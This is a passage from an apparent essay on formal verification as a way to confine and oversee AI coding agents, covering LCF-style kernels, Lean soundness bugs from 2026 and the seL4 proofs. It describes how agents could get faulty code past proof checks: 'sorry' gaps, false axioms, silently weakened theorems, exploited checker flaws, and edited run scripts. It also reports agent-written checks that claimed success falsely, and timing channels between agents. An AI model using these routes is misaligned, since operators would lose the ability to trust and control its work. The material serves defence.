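Necula and Lee (1996), who invented the method, tested it in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* on network packet filters, small programs that run inside the operating system's kernel and pick out the traffic an application wants. Each filter's proof had to be validated only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. Necula reported that the filters ran about ten times faster than equivalents run by the standard interpreter, which checks every memory access as it happens. Producing the proofs was harder. Necula thought his way of generating them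 was unlikely to scale to programs of realistic size, and hoped that compilers would one day emit proofs along with their code.

### Small kernels that make theorems

Provers in the LCF tradition, such as Isabelle and HOL Light, restrict how a program can make a theorem. The tradition is named after Edinburgh LCF, which Robin Milner and his colleagues built in the 1970s. In *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)*, Paulson (2012) quotes the preface to the 1979 Edinburgh LCF manual, according to which every value of the type "thm" must be a theorem because only inferences can compute such values.

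Code outside the prover's kernel can store a theorem or pass it around, but to construct one it has to call a function that the kernel supplies for some rule of inference. One such function takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". If the caller passes anything else, the function fails. If an agent wrote 100,000 lines of proof-search code on top of these functions, a bug in that code might stop it from finding a proof but would not produce a false theorem. *50 years of proof assistants* recounts that the design also saved memory, which was limited at the time, because the system no longer had to keep whole proofs.

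An error in the runtime, or a feature that bypasses the type rules, could let a program forge a theorem, just as it could let a program forge a capability in a memory-safe language.

Bernstein (2026) wrote that HOL Light's kernel had survived particularly intense audits, and gave it as an example of a checker people trust enough to let language models write the proofs.

### A monitor that holds a set of grants

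Suppose the coding agent's sandbox contains a monitor that holds a set of grants, G. An operator can add a grant or revoke one. The specification requires that a request q succeed only if q is in G at that moment. The simplest monitor allows q if it finds q in G, and the proof that it meets the specification takes one line.

A maintaining agent then makes the monitor faster by adding a cache, C, of requests that the monitor has already allowed. The monitor looks in C first and searches G only if q is missing from C. The proof now needs the invariant C ⊆ G, meaning that G still contains every request in the cache. C starts empty, so the invariant holds at the start, and each operation preserves it:

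- Granting g adds g to G, so everything in C is still in G.
- Answering a request adds q to C only after the monitor has found q in G.
- Revoking g removes it from both sets.

A request that succeeds through the cache is in C, and therefore in G.

Suppose the agent's edit is faulty, and revoking g removes it from G but leaves it in C. The operator grants g, the coding agent uses it, the operator revokes it, and the coding agent requests it again. The monitor finds g in C and allows the request. Tests that never revoke a grant after using it will pass, but the proof will fail at the last step, which requires C to be a subset of G without g. That is false whenever g is in C.

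A cleverer proof will not help, because the theorem is now false. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) gives the general reason. Suppose a logic could prove that an unsafe program is safe. Some input makes the program commit a violation after finitely many steps, so a finite calculation can confirm the violation, and the logic can carry out that calculation as a proof. The logic would then prove both that the program is safe and that it is not, which a consistent logic cannot do. For properties of this kind, the operator therefore has to assume only that the logic is consistent, which is weaker than assuming that all its theorems are true.

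If the agent cannot find a proof for a correct edit, the checker rejects that as well, at some cost in time but none in safety. To get the faulty edit accepted, the agent would have to change what the checker checks, or find a flaw in the checker. (It could also exploit a poor specification. A monitor that refuses everything satisfies this one, which also leaves open who may add grants.)

### Who holds the view now

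Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, makes the case most directly. He argues that proofs were rare in industry because they needed scarce experts and years of work, as with the small kernel seL4, and that language models will soon make them much cheaper. He says it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. He describes the checker as small and itself verified, so that getting an invalid proof past it is "virtually impossible". Kleppmann would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it, and he expects programmers to stop reading generated code, just as they don't read a compiler's machine code. The difficult part would then be defining the specification.

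*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a post by a verification researcher, reaches much the same position after an experiment in which a model wrote a 7,800-line compiler proof in about four days. If a verified compiler translated the proved source, users would need to trust only the specification and the checker. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) applies a more cautious version to security software in Ada/SPARK, a language designed for proof. Its method treats the coding agent as unreliable and lets it propose code but never judge it. Proof is the strongest of four checks. The others are tests against published answers, tests against independent implementations such as OpenSSL, and measurements of whether running time depends on secret data. Timing needs its own check because a proof about what a program computes does not cover how long it takes, and so would not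 rule out Lampson's timing channels.

Companies are also investing in the idea. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that &Truth, a start-up co-founded by Clark Barrett of Stanford, hopes to verify the world's software in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. He says Axiom, Logical Intelligence, Anthropic and OpenAI have the same goal. He adds that software is messier than mathematics and that someone must write a specification before verification can start.

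Together, these arguments suggest that proof is particularly suited to overseeing AI, although none of these writers makes the whole case. As models improve, human review falls further behind their output, but the models also get better at writing proofs, and the checker's task stays the same. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports an extreme example from mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude's help, in roughly 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could read that much, but within a day the organisation that develops Lean had run its checker on the proof and declared "full confidence" in it.

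The weak point is that models also get better at finding flaws in checkers. In 2026 they found several in Lean.

### Accepted files that do not prove the theorem

An agent can sometimes get a file accepted without attacking the checker, most easily by leaving a gap in a proof. Lean lets programmers write "sorry" in place of a proof they haven't finished. It turns the gap into an axiom, a statement it accepts without proof. The Lean Language Reference warns that the editor's blue double check marks, which normally indicate a proved theorem, still appear when something the theorem relies on contains such a gap.

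The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains that an author can also add axioms openly, including false ones. In the grants example, an agent could add an axiom that no cached request is ever revoked, and use it to prove the faulty monitor correct. Running a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on reveals such additions. Ordinary proofs rely on at most three standard axioms.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a less obvious case, in which Lean accepted an invalid proof. Lean can settle some questions by running compiled code and accepting the answer as an axiom. The security firm's staff, working with GPT-5.6, found a text-handling function whose compiled version differed from its logical definition. When asked for one byte at a position extremely far past the end of a string, the definition gives an empty string, but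 the compiled code returned the whole original string. They used this mismatch to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and because anything follows from a contradiction, they could then "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel had worked as designed, and the proof's list of axioms included an extra entry showing that it relied on compiled code. An operator would have had to read that list to catch the problem, because the proof still passed the check.

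An agent can also change the theorem. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that models sometimes silently weaken a statement to make it easier to prove. The checker will then correctly accept the proof. For the monitor, the agent might restrict the theorem to requests that are not in the cache. A list of axioms would not reveal this, so someone has to compare the statement with the original. In May 2025, after DeepSeek had found a bug, Rute (2025) asked in *What are all the checks in Mathlib* whether Lean's main mathematics library made such a comparison. In a related discussion, Rute (2025) proposed that one party write the reference theorem and a tool confirm that the untrusted agent's proof has the same statement. SafeVerify, a package listed on Reservoir, takes a similar approach. It takes a file of statements with the proofs left blank and a second file that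 fills them in, runs both through the kernel again, and permits only the standard axioms.

### Soundness bugs in Lean

A flaw in the checker itself is more serious. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) defines a soundness bug as one that lets someone prove a false statement, which in practice means producing a proof of "False" that the kernel certifies. Any other statement can then be proved from "False", including that the faulty monitor is correct.

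Lean's developers fixed five such bugs between July and September 2026, four in the kernel and one in the runtime beneath it. People working with AI models found all five. The table draws on the Lean Language Reference's release notes *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) and *Lean 4.33.1* (2026). "Comparator" is the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs that may be dishonest. Nanoda and lean4lean are separate checkers for Lean proofs.

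| Release | Flaw | Found by | Effect on other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | A malicious program in the kernel's own process could get a false proof accepted | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator was not affected |
| 28 July | The kernel skipped a check on some parameters of nested data types | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Comparator was affected; up-to-date nanoda was not |
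| 21 August | The answer to "are these two terms equal?" could depend on earlier questions | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Nanoda rejected the false proofs |
| 21 August | The kernel treated some malformed terms as ordinary data | Selsam, with the same models | Nanoda accepted the false proof; lean4lean is believed unaffected |
| 21 August | A 32-bit counter in the runtime could overflow and corrupt memory | Selsam, with the same models | Kernels not built on Lean's runtime were unaffected |

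The equality bug shows how an optimisation can break a kernel. Lean's equality test never accepts unequal terms, but it sometimes rejects equal ones. To save time, the kernel grouped terms it had found equal. If it had matched a with b and b with c, it would then treat a and c as equal, even though the direct test would have rejected them. Other parts of the kernel relied on getting the same result every time. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to build two different proofs of False. Like the monitor's stale cache, the fault came from reusing earlier results.

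On 25 July Kumar demonstrated his bug by publishing a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about number sequences generated by a simple rule. Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda. According to the postmortem excerpted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof exploited two unrelated bugs. It contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted, at the point that Lean's kernel never inspected. Nanoda's developer had fixed that second bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

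Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a response to the Collatz episode, notes that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle, and that a new bug could turn up at any time.

These cases weaken Kleppmann's claim of "virtually impossible", but mainly for hostile authors. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), Selsam's three bugs need a deliberately constructed input and don't arise from ordinary source code. A careless agent is very unlikely to trigger one and prove a faulty monitor correct by accident. An agent that searches for such a flaw might find one, and so might an agent with no hostile aim. Metz describes how companies train models to write Lean by trial and error. If the reward depends only on whether the checker accepts the proof, the model gets the same reward for exploiting a flaw as for proving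 the theorem.

### The verified zlib

Even a perfect checker would not verify the software that the proved program runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a direct test of this on lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip and its proofs in Lean without human help. One of the main theorems is that compressing any input smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing the result gives back exactly the original data.

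The author set a Claude agent to attack the library with fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to find any that make it fail. He first removed the theorems and documentation, so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up, and took out an optional link to the original C library. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours across six parts of the library, including gzip decompression and the unpacking of ZIP and tar archives. It used tools that detect memory errors, and wrote 48 files by hand in the style of known attacks on zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, it found four inputs that crashed the program and traced the problems to two bugs.

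One was in lean-zip's archive reader, which none of the theorems covered. A ZIP file records the compressed size of each item, and the reader requested that much memory without checking it against the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and stop. The standard unzip program handles such files properly.

The other bug was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime requests n + 24 bytes, using the extra space for bookkeeping. On a 64-bit machine this sum wraps around at 2⁶⁴, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. It then reads data into them as if it had reserved the full amount. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this too. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to the latest test build of 11 April 2026.

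The agent found no memory errors in the application code, which is an impressive result for a compression library. The theorem above can explain only part of this result, because it covers data that lean-zip has compressed, and an attacker would send data that lean-zip never produced. Lean probably explains much of the rest, since, like other memory-safe languages, it prevents programs from reading or writing outside their arrays. Claude, which assessed the code without knowing that it was verified, also credited Lean's type system.

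The runtime bug matters more for confinement. If a company wrote its monitor in Lean and proved it correct, the monitor would still run on the same C++ code, and such an overflow might corrupt the set of grants in memory. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* explains more generally that a safety proof is about a model of how the program executes, so the theorem can be true of the model while the real machine does something else.

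### Checking the checker

Defenders of proof can answer many of these problems with better procedures. The Lean Language Reference treats AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious, and sets out increasingly strict checks. An operator can set the theorem statement in advance, list the axioms, and recheck the proof in a process that runs none of the agent's code. These steps would catch gaps, added axioms, altered theorems and the bug that Hulin found.

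They would not have caught the other four soundness bugs, so the operator also needs a second checker that different people wrote. The Hindustan Times article argues that a bug in one version of Lean's kernel is unlikely to be present in another. The record from 2026 is a little less reassuring, since Nanoda shared one of Selsam's bugs, and Lean4lean shared Kumar's because that part of its code had been ported from the official kernel. Still, each of the four bugs appears to be absent from the current version of at least one of these two separate checkers. An operator who ran both and kept them up to date would have been much better protected than one who ran either alone. The Collatz disproof shows that an attacker can combine a different bug for each checker, although each added checker makes that harder.

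A more ambitious answer is to prove the checker correct. *Keel* (2026) does this for a modern descendant of Necula's packet filters. Linux can run small programs, called BPF programs, inside its kernel, and an untrusted author can submit one with a certificate to show that it is safe. An earlier system, BCF, checks these certificates with unverified code. *Keel* tested both checkers with altered certificates and found several bugs in BCF's. Three of them gave untrusted authors a way to attack the kernel, because a certificate as small as 180 bytes could make the checker read from an invalid address and trigger a kernel fault. *Keel*'s proof rules out accepting an invalid certificate, but it still relies on a C compiler and on real memory behaving as the proof's model assumes, so *Keel* also used fuzzing to test those assumptions.

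Agents can also write verified checkers. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents, mostly copies of Claude Opus 5.5, wrote 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust to check the answers of untrusted automated solvers. The researchers report that the trusted base no longer includes any of the agents' code, tests or reports. It still includes proof kernels, compilers, a few parsers, the specifications and the tools that protect the specifications from alteration.

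In every case where the project's outside checks caught a fault, the agents' own checks had already passed. One validator reported complete success although its rules admitted a false proof. One set of parser tests also passed three deliberately broken versions of the parser. One checker had a valid proof but could print the wrong verdict because of a fault in its output step, which the proof did not cover. The researchers conclude that only checks the agents cannot influence count as evidence. A company that relied on proofs would therefore still need to prevent its agents from editing the specification, the checkers and the script that runs them. An agent that could edit the script could make it report success without running any checker.

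## What the seL4 proofs establish and what they assume

The seL4 kernel shows how much can be proved about a whole layer of enforcing code. It is a microkernel, meaning it manages only threads, memory, messages, interrupts and capabilities, and leaves drivers, file systems and networking to ordinary programs on top of it. It can also act as a hypervisor and run complete Linux systems side by side. A company could give each coding agent its own Linux virtual machine and rely on about 10,000 lines of verified C, instead of a shared Linux kernel, to keep the agents apart.

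The research group Trustworthy Systems, now part of UNSW Sydney, completed the first proof in 2009. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the group eliminated the last "sorry", which marks a missing proof in Isabelle as in Lean, on 29 July. Later work added theorems about security, the compiled binary and more kinds of processor. These theorems would hold equally for a kernel that agents wrote, but they depend on assumptions, some of which are harder to satisfy on a server running many agents than in a small device.

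### How the kernel controls access

The kernel keeps everything it manages in objects, such as thread objects and page table objects. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains that a program can refer to an object only through a capability. A thread cannot stop another thread unless it has a capability to that thread's object. It can use only the capabilities it can reach from a root the kernel has assigned to it.

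Two threads exchange messages through an object called an endpoint. The sender needs the right to send to it, and the receiver needs the right to receive from it. If the sender also has the grant right, it can send capabilities through the endpoint, so rights can spread while the system runs. A useful security theorem has to bound that spread.

### Refinement from the specification to the C code

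The proofs connect four descriptions of the same kernel.

1. The abstract specification states what each system call does and leaves out how.
2. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms.
3. The C code is what programmers compile.
4. The binary is what the processor runs.

Each description refines the one above it. A concrete program C refines an abstract description A if C never does anything that A forbids. In symbols, ⟦C⟧ ⊆ ⟦A⟧, where ⟦X⟧ is the set of behaviours that X allows. If every behaviour of A has some property, and P is the set of behaviours with that property, then ⟦C⟧ ⊆ ⟦A⟧ ⊆ P, so every behaviour of C has the property too. The same reasoning applies to any number of successive refinements.

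These sets are infinite, so nobody can compare them one behaviour at a time. The usual method is to define a relation R between abstract and concrete states and prove two things. First, every starting state of the concrete program has a related abstract starting state. Second, if R(a, c) holds and the concrete program can step from c to c′, the abstract description can move from a to some a′ such that R(a′, c′) holds. By induction, every concrete run, however long, has a matching abstract run.

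In the example of the monitor with a cache, the abstract monitor holds only the set of grants G, while the concrete one holds G and the cache C. R holds when both monitors have the same G and C ⊆ G. So whenever the concrete monitor allows a request it finds in C, the abstract monitor would allow it too. The faulty edit to the cache breaks R, so the proof fails.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* calls the result functional correctness, meaning that the C code does what the specification describes "and nothing more". This rules out buffer overflows, null-pointer errors and similar faults in the verified code. One such fault might let a program forge a capability, so ruling them out matters even to an operator who never reads the specification.

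Some properties of a specification don't automatically hold for its implementation. Suppose a specification lets the kernel return any free memory address. An implementation could pick an address that encodes another program's secret, and the specification would still allow each run. The leak appears only when comparing runs with different secrets. A proof of confidentiality therefore needs a specification that leaves no such choice open where another program could see the result.

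### Removing the compiler from the trusted computing base

The first proof, published in *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2010), covered the kernel only down to its C code. It assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. Thompson's corrupted compiler could therefore have put a back door into the kernel without affecting the proof.

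Binary verification deals with this by checking the compiler's output. An automatic tool tries to prove that the kernel's machine code implements its C code. The proof covers only the kernel, not the compiler's translation of other programs. If the compiler drops a permission check from the kernel, the machine code no longer implements the C, and the proof fails. C also has many obscure rules, and a compiler may interpret them differently from the formal account of C that the proofs use. Nick Spinale of Colias Group notes in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that binary verification catches such differences wherever they affect the kernel.

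Binary verification requires trusted proof tools instead of the second, trusted compiler that diverse double-compiling requires. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists four: Isabelle/HOL, HOL4 and the automated solvers Z3 and SONOLAR. It acknowledges that the solvers do not offer the same assurance as Isabelle/HOL and HOL4, which build every theorem through a small proof kernel.

The tool covers only the verified C code. The same compiler also translates the kernel's boot code, which no current proof covers, so an attacker who controlled the compiler could still tamper with the boot code.

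Coverage also depends on the processor. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* claims binary verification for 32-bit Arm (ARMv7) and 64-bit RISC-V, an open processor design. Spinale is extending the tool with funding from the foundation. On 64-bit Arm and on x86, which most servers use, the compiler is still in the TCB, and a company worried about the compiler would have to use another method, such as diverse double-compiling.

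### Three security theorems

A kernel can match its specification and still be insecure if the specification lets programs take one another's rights. The security theorems rule out such a flaw in the specification. They use a policy, P, that assigns every kernel object to a component and lists which rights each component may hold over which others. A component might be a single program or a Linux virtual machine.

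Sewell and colleagues proved the first two theorems in 2011. The machine-checked versions have more conditions, but their core is as follows.

**Authority confinement.** Let auth(s) be the rights that the capabilities in state s confer, and let P be the rights that the policy allows. If auth(s₀) ⊆ P in the starting state s₀, then auth(s) ⊆ P in every reachable state s. No sequence of system calls can then give a component a right that the policy does not allow it.

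**Integrity.** Suppose component x runs and the system moves from state s to state s′. Then for every object o, either s′(o) = s(o) or P allows x to change o.

Authority confinement has a precursor in EROS, an earlier capability operating system. In 2000 Jonathan Shapiro and Sam Weber proved that a subsystem in EROS stays confined if it passes a simple check on its initial capabilities. They proved this for a model of the system, so a programming error in the real kernel could still have broken confinement. In seL4, the refinement proof extends the result to the C code.

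Murray and colleagues followed in 2013 with a proof of confidentiality. The notation s ≈ᵈ t means that component d cannot tell states s and t apart. We assume that the same component x is running in both states.

**Confidentiality** means that if s ≈ᵈ t, and also s ≈ˣ t whenever the policy lets information flow from x to d, then s′ ≈ᵈ t′ after one step. What is visible to d after the step can depend on x's data only if the policy lets information flow from x to d.

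The technical name is intransitive noninterference. "Intransitive" means that even if A may inform B and B may inform C, the policy can still forbid A from informing C directly. An operator can therefore force all of a component's output through a filter.

The confidentiality theorem holds under more restrictive conditions than the other two. According to 2013 slides from NICTA, the Australian research centre where the group then worked, the original version did not allow devices to access memory directly or the kernel to deliver device interrupts. The seL4 Foundation adds that confidentiality holds between the domains of a special scheduler, not between arbitrary threads. That scheduler gives each domain a fixed share of time, so any time an agent doesn't use is wasted, which would be expensive for a cloud company.

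### A policy with three components

Suppose a coding agent may reach the network only to fetch packages. The system has three components: a Linux virtual machine, A, that contains the agent; a filter, F, that checks requests; and a driver, N, that controls the network card. A sends requests to F through endpoint e₁, and F passes acceptable ones to N through endpoint e₂. Leaving out the replies, the policy is

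P = {(A, send, e₁), (F, receive, e₁), (F, send, e₂), (N, receive, e₂)},

together with each component's full rights over its own memory.

Suppose the agent takes over the Linux kernel in A and uses it to make arbitrary system calls. The integrity theorem gives these limits.

| Object | Can A change it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A's own memory | Yes | A has full rights over it |
| F's message buffer and thread state | Yes, by sending a message | A may send to e₁, from which F receives |
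| F's list of permitted packages | No | P gives A no right over F's memory |
| N's memory | No | P gives A no right over N or e₂ |

No step that A takes changes any object o in N, so s′(o) = s(o). This remains true because authority confinement prevents A from ever acquiring a capability to e₂ or to N's memory. Both guarantees hold however the agent behaves.

The theorem does not show that F filters correctly. If F forwards a forbidden request, N's buffer changes while F is running, which P allows. If a malformed request lets the agent take control of F, the agent gains all of F's rights and can send N any message, although it still cannot write to N's memory. The proofs reduce the question of whether the agent can reach a forbidden site to whether F and N work correctly. F might be short enough to prove correct, or at least to read.

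The limits also depend on the system starting in a state that matches P. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* says that a system of moderate size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and that errors in configuring them could violate security. The engineers therefore draw the components and connections in a tool called CAmkES, which generates the detailed list of capabilities and a proof that the list allows the same connections between components as the drawing. A separate program creates the objects when the machine starts. At the time of the article, the proof about that program covered a precise model of it but not yet its code.

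### The helicopter test

The US defence research agency DARPA funded the best-known test of these ideas, on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013, a "red team" of professional penetration testers attacked the helicopter's original software. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the team could have crashed the helicopter or diverted it anywhere they chose.

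Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the software of the mission computer, which talks to the ground station and runs the camera. They first moved the existing Linux system into a virtual machine on seL4, which did not improve security by itself. Next they split the system into several parts with narrow connections between them, and rewrote the most important parts to run directly on seL4. The camera software stayed in a Linux virtual machine, which the engineers expected to have vulnerabilities.

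For the second round, the red team received all the source code and documentation and access to all external communications. It also had root access to the camera's virtual machine, as if it had already broken in. In February 2017 the helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board, while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight, and the pilot never touched the controls. The attackers could not get out of the camera's virtual machine. At worst, they could send false data from there to the program that managed the mission, which checked the data it received.

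This setup is close to the position of a coding agent with full control of its own virtual machine, so the result is encouraging. But it does not measure how much the proofs contributed, because between the two rounds the engineers also divided up the software, encrypted the communications and rewrote important parts in a safer language. Some of these changes might have stopped the attackers even on an unverified kernel. The Anderson panel's warning about failed attacks also applies. According to the article, the argument linking the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole helicopter remained informal.

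### What the proofs cost

The 2009 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C. Its proof took 20 person-years and around 200,000 lines, or roughly 23 lines for each line of C. The seL4 Foundation now puts the verified code at 10,000 lines, and Trustworthy Systems puts the proofs at nearly 1 million. The ratio is now closer to 100 to 1, but the proofs cover many more properties and several processor families, so the increase doesn't mean that proof has become four times harder.

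Proving a larger kernel correct would take disproportionately more effort. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, treats the effort as growing with the square of the specification's size, n. Dividing a system into k equal modules could in theory reduce the effort from n² to k(n/k)² = n²/k. He calls this highly optimistic, because the modules' specifications would add up to more than n. Modularity also wouldn't help much with seL4 itself, whose functions depend heavily on one another. His estimate explains the appeal of a small kernel with separate components on top, and suggests that nobody will prove the whole of Linux correct in this way unless proofs come to require far less effort.

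### Assumptions that have failed

A proof about code depends on assumptions about everything the code runs on and interacts with. The seL4 Foundation publishes the assumptions behind the seL4 proofs, and the main ones are listed below.

| Assumption | What it covers |
|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct | About 340 lines on Arm, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel |
| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | Low-level operations that the proof's model of the machine leaves out |
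| The boot code is correct | About 1,200 lines that run before the proofs begin to apply |
| The hardware works | No tampering, no faults, and behaviour that matches the formal model |
| Devices do not overwrite memory | Any device with direct memory access (DMA), such as most network cards |
| The conditions on virtual memory are complete | An argument that people made by hand and the prover did not check for gaps |

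The foundation also assumes that the logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked this proof correctly, but it considers the items in the table much more likely to cause problems.

Experience supports that view. The foundation reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code, or an integrity defect since the integrity proof. It also reports that people have found small defects in every category of unverified code. The foundation has an interest in reporting a good record, but the kernel is open source, and anyone who found a counterexample would have good reason to publish it.

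Some of the defects in unverified code were serious. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), dated 22 July, describes three:

- On 32-bit Arm, a program could crash the whole system by asking the kernel to clean the cache for memory that was no longer in use. The flaw was in every earlier version, including verified ones, because the proofs assume that cache operations are safe.
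- On Arm processors in virtualisation mode, the kernel failed to save and restore one register when it switched between programs, so one virtual machine could change a value that another was about to read. This flaw also affected verified versions, because the proofs assume that switching works.
- On x86 with virtualisation, which has no proof, a hostile guest could work with a hostile virtual-machine monitor to run its own code inside the kernel. A guest could not do this alone.

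Exploiting the first flaw requires capabilities that ordinary components don't have in systems built with the usual tools. But a proof that excludes an operation doesn't protect against an attacker who uses that operation. For the next release, 17.0.0, the seL4 Foundation audited the unproved code in its verified versions and thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues that the release fixed.

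A company that lets agents maintain its kernel can use the list of assumptions to decide what people should review. If an agent put a flaw in the verified C, the proof should fail, but a flaw in the boot or assembly code would not break any proof. Those parts come to about 1,500 lines on Arm, which people could read closely after every change, along with any change to the specification or the theorems.

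### Devices that write to memory

In the three-component example, the network driver could bypass the kernel's isolation through the network card. A card with DMA writes incoming data straight into memory, at addresses that its driver supplies. The kernel's page tables restrict the driver's memory access but not the card's. A faulty or hostile driver could therefore make the card overwrite the kernel, and the integrity theorem would no longer apply. This puts the driver N in the TCB of every limit in the example.

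Many processors have a unit called an IOMMU, which restricts the memory that each device can reach. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* says that no verified version of seL4 takes it into account. An operator can still use an IOMMU, but has to trust unverified code to set it up.

The other solution is to prove the driver correct, and researchers have started to do so. Gus O'Hanley of Galois reports in the seL4 Foundation's summit abstracts that his team verified an existing Ethernet driver written in C, along with a model of the device worked out from a datasheet. Liam Murphy of UNSW warns in the same collection that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete. He is working on an open hardware design from which he can extract proved device descriptions. His approach wouldn't help with a commercial network card whose design is secret.

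### Timing

The confidentiality theorem does not cover Lampson's last covert channel, in which one program slows the machine down for another. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes how this channel works on a modern processor. A Trojan program, T, and a spy, S, share no memory but do share a cache, which holds recently used data so that programs can read it faster. S fills part of the cache with its own data. To send a one, T reads enough of its own memory to push S's data out of the cache, and to send a zero it does nothing. S then times how long it takes to read its data again, and records a one if the read is slow or a zero if it is fast.

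Researchers call the remedy time protection. It has three parts:

1. Partition the large caches, so that T and S never use the same part.
2. Flush the small caches and other temporary state inside the processor core whenever the kernel switches from T to S, so that S always finds the same contents.
3. Pad the switch by waiting until a fixed time before S starts, because the flush may take longer or shorter depending on what T did.

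Sison reports that Ge and colleagues built time protection into an experimental version of seL4 and found that it worked as far as the hardware allowed. The x86 and Arm processors they tested had no instruction for flushing some of the state, and some had no way to disable the feature involved, so the kernel could not close some channels. Sison's group and researchers at ETH Zürich now have an experimental RISC-V processor with the missing instructions. The group is still working on a proof that seL4 enforces time protection on such hardware.

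One-way communication makes this harder. If the policy lets S send data to T through shared memory but doesn't let T send data to S, T can still signal to S, because reading the shared page changes what is in the cache. The kernel then has to flush just the part of the large cache that holds the shared page, which requires another hardware feature.

Most companies will run agents on ordinary processors for years to come. If they worry about two agents passing secrets through timing, they will have to put the agents on separate machines or accept some leakage.

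### Programs that rely on the kernel

A company that ran its monitor as a program on seL4 might prove the monitor correct too. That proof would need facts about the kernel in the form {P} c {Q}, which means that if P is true before system call c, Q is true when the call returns. For example, if a signal is waiting when the monitor makes a system call to receive one, the call should return that signal and leave the rest of the monitor's memory unchanged.

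Sison points out that nobody has yet proved such statements about seL4. The C code provably implements the abstract specification, but there is no proof that the specification agrees with the manual, which describes in English what each call does. Other researchers have verified the main loop of an seL4 library by assuming the statements they needed. O'Hanley's driver proof similarly replaced the system calls with simple stand-ins.

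Calls that wait are the hardest to verify. If no signal is available, the monitor's call blocks, and the kernel may handle any number of calls and interrupts from other programs before one of them sends the signal. A proof has to treat all of this as a single operation and show that nothing disturbed the monitor while it waited. As far as Sison knows, no project had done this for a call that waits on another program. His group has nearly finished the proofs for a few important cases.

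Until that work is complete, a verified monitor on a verified kernel would have a sound proof for each part, but only an informal argument connecting the two proofs. That argument is unlikely to be wrong for a simple monitor that makes only a few kinds of system call, but an operator could not claim a proof about the combined system.

### Which versions of the kernel have which proofs

Each proof applies to a particular kernel configuration on a particular type of processor. In 2024, the slide deck *sel4 verification* reported 18 verified configurations out of 32. The table combines the foundation's list with later announcements.

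| Version | C code meets the specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary matches the C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm with virtualisation | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm with virtualisation | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes, since 2021 | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, real-time version | Yes, since 2026 | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No |

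(The foundation's list omits binary verification for RISC-V, but Trustworthy Systems reports it.)

The new proofs for 64-bit Arm matter most for agents. An agent usually needs an ordinary Linux system, and running one at full speed in a virtual machine requires the processor's virtualisation features. Only the 64-bit Arm version of seL4 has both support for those features and the security theorems. Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the original verification, finished proving the last of these theorems, confidentiality, in 2026.

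Virtual machines made the proofs harder. Ryan Barry of Proofcraft explains in the summit abstracts that the kernel loads part of a virtual processor's state into real registers, where it may remain after the kernel switches to something else. Tracking this state required new proof techniques. The register flaw that the foundation fixed in July arose in the same area, but in low-level code that the proofs assume is correct.

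### Between seL4 and a server full of agents

People have mostly used seL4 in vehicles, aircraft and other devices whose set of programs is fixed in advance. A server that runs agents differs from these devices in several ways, each of which takes it further outside what the proofs cover.

Most servers use x86 processors, for which seL4 has no security theorems and no proof that covers virtualisation. The flaw that let a guest and its monitor take over the kernel was in the x86 virtualisation code. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed an earlier flaw in that code that had been present since version 4.0.0. Using an Arm server avoids this x86 problem but not the others.

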